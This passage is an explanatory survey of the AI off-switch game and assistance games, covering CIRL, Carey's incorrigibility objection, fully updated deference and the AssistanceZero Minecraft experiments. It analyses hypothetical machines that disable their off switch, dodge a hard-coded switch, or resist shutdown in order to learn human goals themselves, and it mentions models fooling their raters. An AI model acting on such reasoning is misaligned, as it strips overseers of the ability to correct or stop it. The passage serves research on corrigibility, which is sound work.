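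| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Gain over the next best option | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting for the human to decide, and if the human ever makes mistakes, the machine does better by disabling the switch. With the 60% belief, waiting for a human who errs at a rate $e$ is worth $6 - 14e$. At an error rate of one half, the human's decisions are no better than chance and waiting is worth −1. The machine would then switch itself off, since acting is worth even less than waiting.

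Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the child doesn't.

Adults may do better than a fixed error rate suggests, because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper's model of such a person, the chance of allowing the action is $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ now means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 5$, the person stops a +10 action 12% of the time but allows a −20 action only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.1 in the 60% case, which is close to the 6 it is worth with a perfect human.

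Making the machine as unsure as possible would make it less useful. If an action really has a 99% chance of being good and the human errs 10% of the time, a machine that always waits loses about 0.8 points per decision compared with one that acts. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several other models of human error, the basic result that when the human isn't fully rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

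### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human $H$ and a machine $R$ act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows at the start. Both try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, the $a_t$ are the two players' actions and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In the off-switch game, $\theta$ is the value of the action and each player moves at most once. Inverse reward design fits too, if one counts writing the proxy as the human's move. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. A good design, on its account, neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown,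 and still pursues its goals effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

Fern and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others reintroduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Russell has argued that they could form the core of a method for controlling superintelligent AI. A language model in an assistance game can't gain by fooling the people who rate it, as it can in the usual training with a learned reward model, because its reward depends on what the human actually wants.

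### When each side knows something different

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

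| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So an AI should sometimes act without asking the person it helps, even if she is perfectly rational and it has exactly her interests.

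The AI could solve this by telling her which code it has. She would then run only code that matches her system, for an average payoff of 2, and the AI could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, letting the two exchange a limited message makes the AI defer less often. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can have the same effect.

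Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case where the human knows exactly what she wants but can't communicate it. She and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. She wants the first, but the robot initially assigns 80% probability to the second.

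If the robot assumes she is simply building, it expects her to put her block at the side every time for the first shape and half the time for the second. When she puts it there, the robot raises the probability of the first shape from 20% to only about 33%, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the result. Putting her block on top would also be wrong, so she has no move that can correct the robot.

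A robot that assumes the human is choosing her move to inform it will infer the right shape. If she wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a class of games in which the human loses nothing by signalling. They tested it only by calculation on the block example. If people expect the robot to respond almost perfectly to what it believes, the signal can also be extremely faint, and then only a nearly perfect human would send it reliably.

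### Carey's objection

In both examples, the machine at least considers the true possibility. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error excludes it.

An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. The AI is uncertain about $\theta$ but not about the sign, and because both values are greater than 1, nothing the human could tell it about $\theta$ would change its choice.

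In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help her if the AI decides whether to obey it.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch. The human can then order the safe action and shut down an AI that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid situations where the switch works if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too, and then nobody gains anything. Offering exactly the reward the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch would leave it worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly better off, for instance because it could use the switch's parts for something else.

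None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. A defender can also say that the faulty AI wasn't uncertain enough. Suppose it had allowed a 10% chance that its sign was wrong, and expected the human to give the wrong order one time in 200. An order to take the safe action would then make it about 92% sure that its sign was wrong, and it would obey.

Carey answers that such an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its prior and how it classifies actions, and nobody can compute with that many possibilities. One proposed safeguard has the AI follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicted those orders badly. But an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one would count both as the same, so its predictions would look perfect.

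He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks someone could probably describe a suitable system within CIRL, but he objects to relying on uncertainty in place of a working switch.

### Fully updated deference

A second objection applies even if the machine is programmed correctly. A machine that defers to a human because she knows more might prefer to learn what she knows and then stop deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

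Suppose a machine considers three goals equally likely to be the right one, and the best outcome for each is worth 1 by that goal and 0 by the others. Acting on a guess is then worth a third. Shutting down is worth 0.6 if people then pursue the right goal with 60% success. A third option is to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows the goal, and then pursue that goal itself. If this works 95% of the time, it is the best of the three. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain about the goal.

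The off-switch game has no such option, because the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. In the 60% case, suppose the machine could disable its switch and find out the action's value for itself, losing 1 point in the process. That would be worth 5 points. The machine would still wait for a perfect human, because waiting would be worth 6, but not for one who is wrong 20% of the time, because waiting would then be worth 3.2.

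The repairs that Arbital considers all fail. If designers make the machine believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, they remove its reason to think that people will pursue the right goal. If people do things that are fairly good for every remaining goal, the machine can probably do such things better. If no evidence could settle which goal is right, the machine will eventually average over the remaining goals, and from then on it behaves as if it had a single fixed goal.

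One reply is that a machine that has learned the right goal doesn't need an off switch. Arbital agrees, adding that a prior which reliably led to the right goal would reduce the whole alignment problem to building an AI with that prior. As of 2017, however, every formal proposal for such a prior had failed immediately. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

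This objection and Carey's both depend on whether the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers. If it is, learning should lead the machine towards what people want, but if it isn't, more learning only makes the machine surer of something false, and it stops deferring when people most need it to. Arbital suggests that the machine would have to believe its own reasoning about its goal might be flawed in a way that further evidence can't fix, but nobody has made that idea precise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions Christiano's alternative, in which training rewards deference directly and makes it a stable habit, so that it no longer has to follow from uncertainty.

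### Larger games

Until recently, experiments on assistance games used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players earn a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

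An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and most of the blocks it placed at first were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the team warns that this could teach an assistant to stop the human from building.

In their algorithm, a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next move from what has happened so far, and a search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The team compared it with an assistant that only predicts what a human builder would do, and with one they trained further to imitate an expert helper. The figures are for a simulated human.

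| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts human builders | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also accepted corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it worked out the right height and removed the rest.

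This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can be practical at scale. It hardly tests the two objections, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, the reward was correct by construction, and the assistant's prior wasn't missing anything equivalent to lava.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch an assistance game for language models, in which chat messages are the moves and $\theta$ is a description of the user's task. A second model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Such an assistant should learn to ask when a request is unclear, but current training seems to discourage this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents.

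*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds a game of this kind, with the user's intention written in ordinary language. The assistant can ask a question or act, and it predicts the user's answers with an internal model of the user. That model deliberately differs from the simulator that stands in for the user, because an assistant would never have a perfect model of real users.
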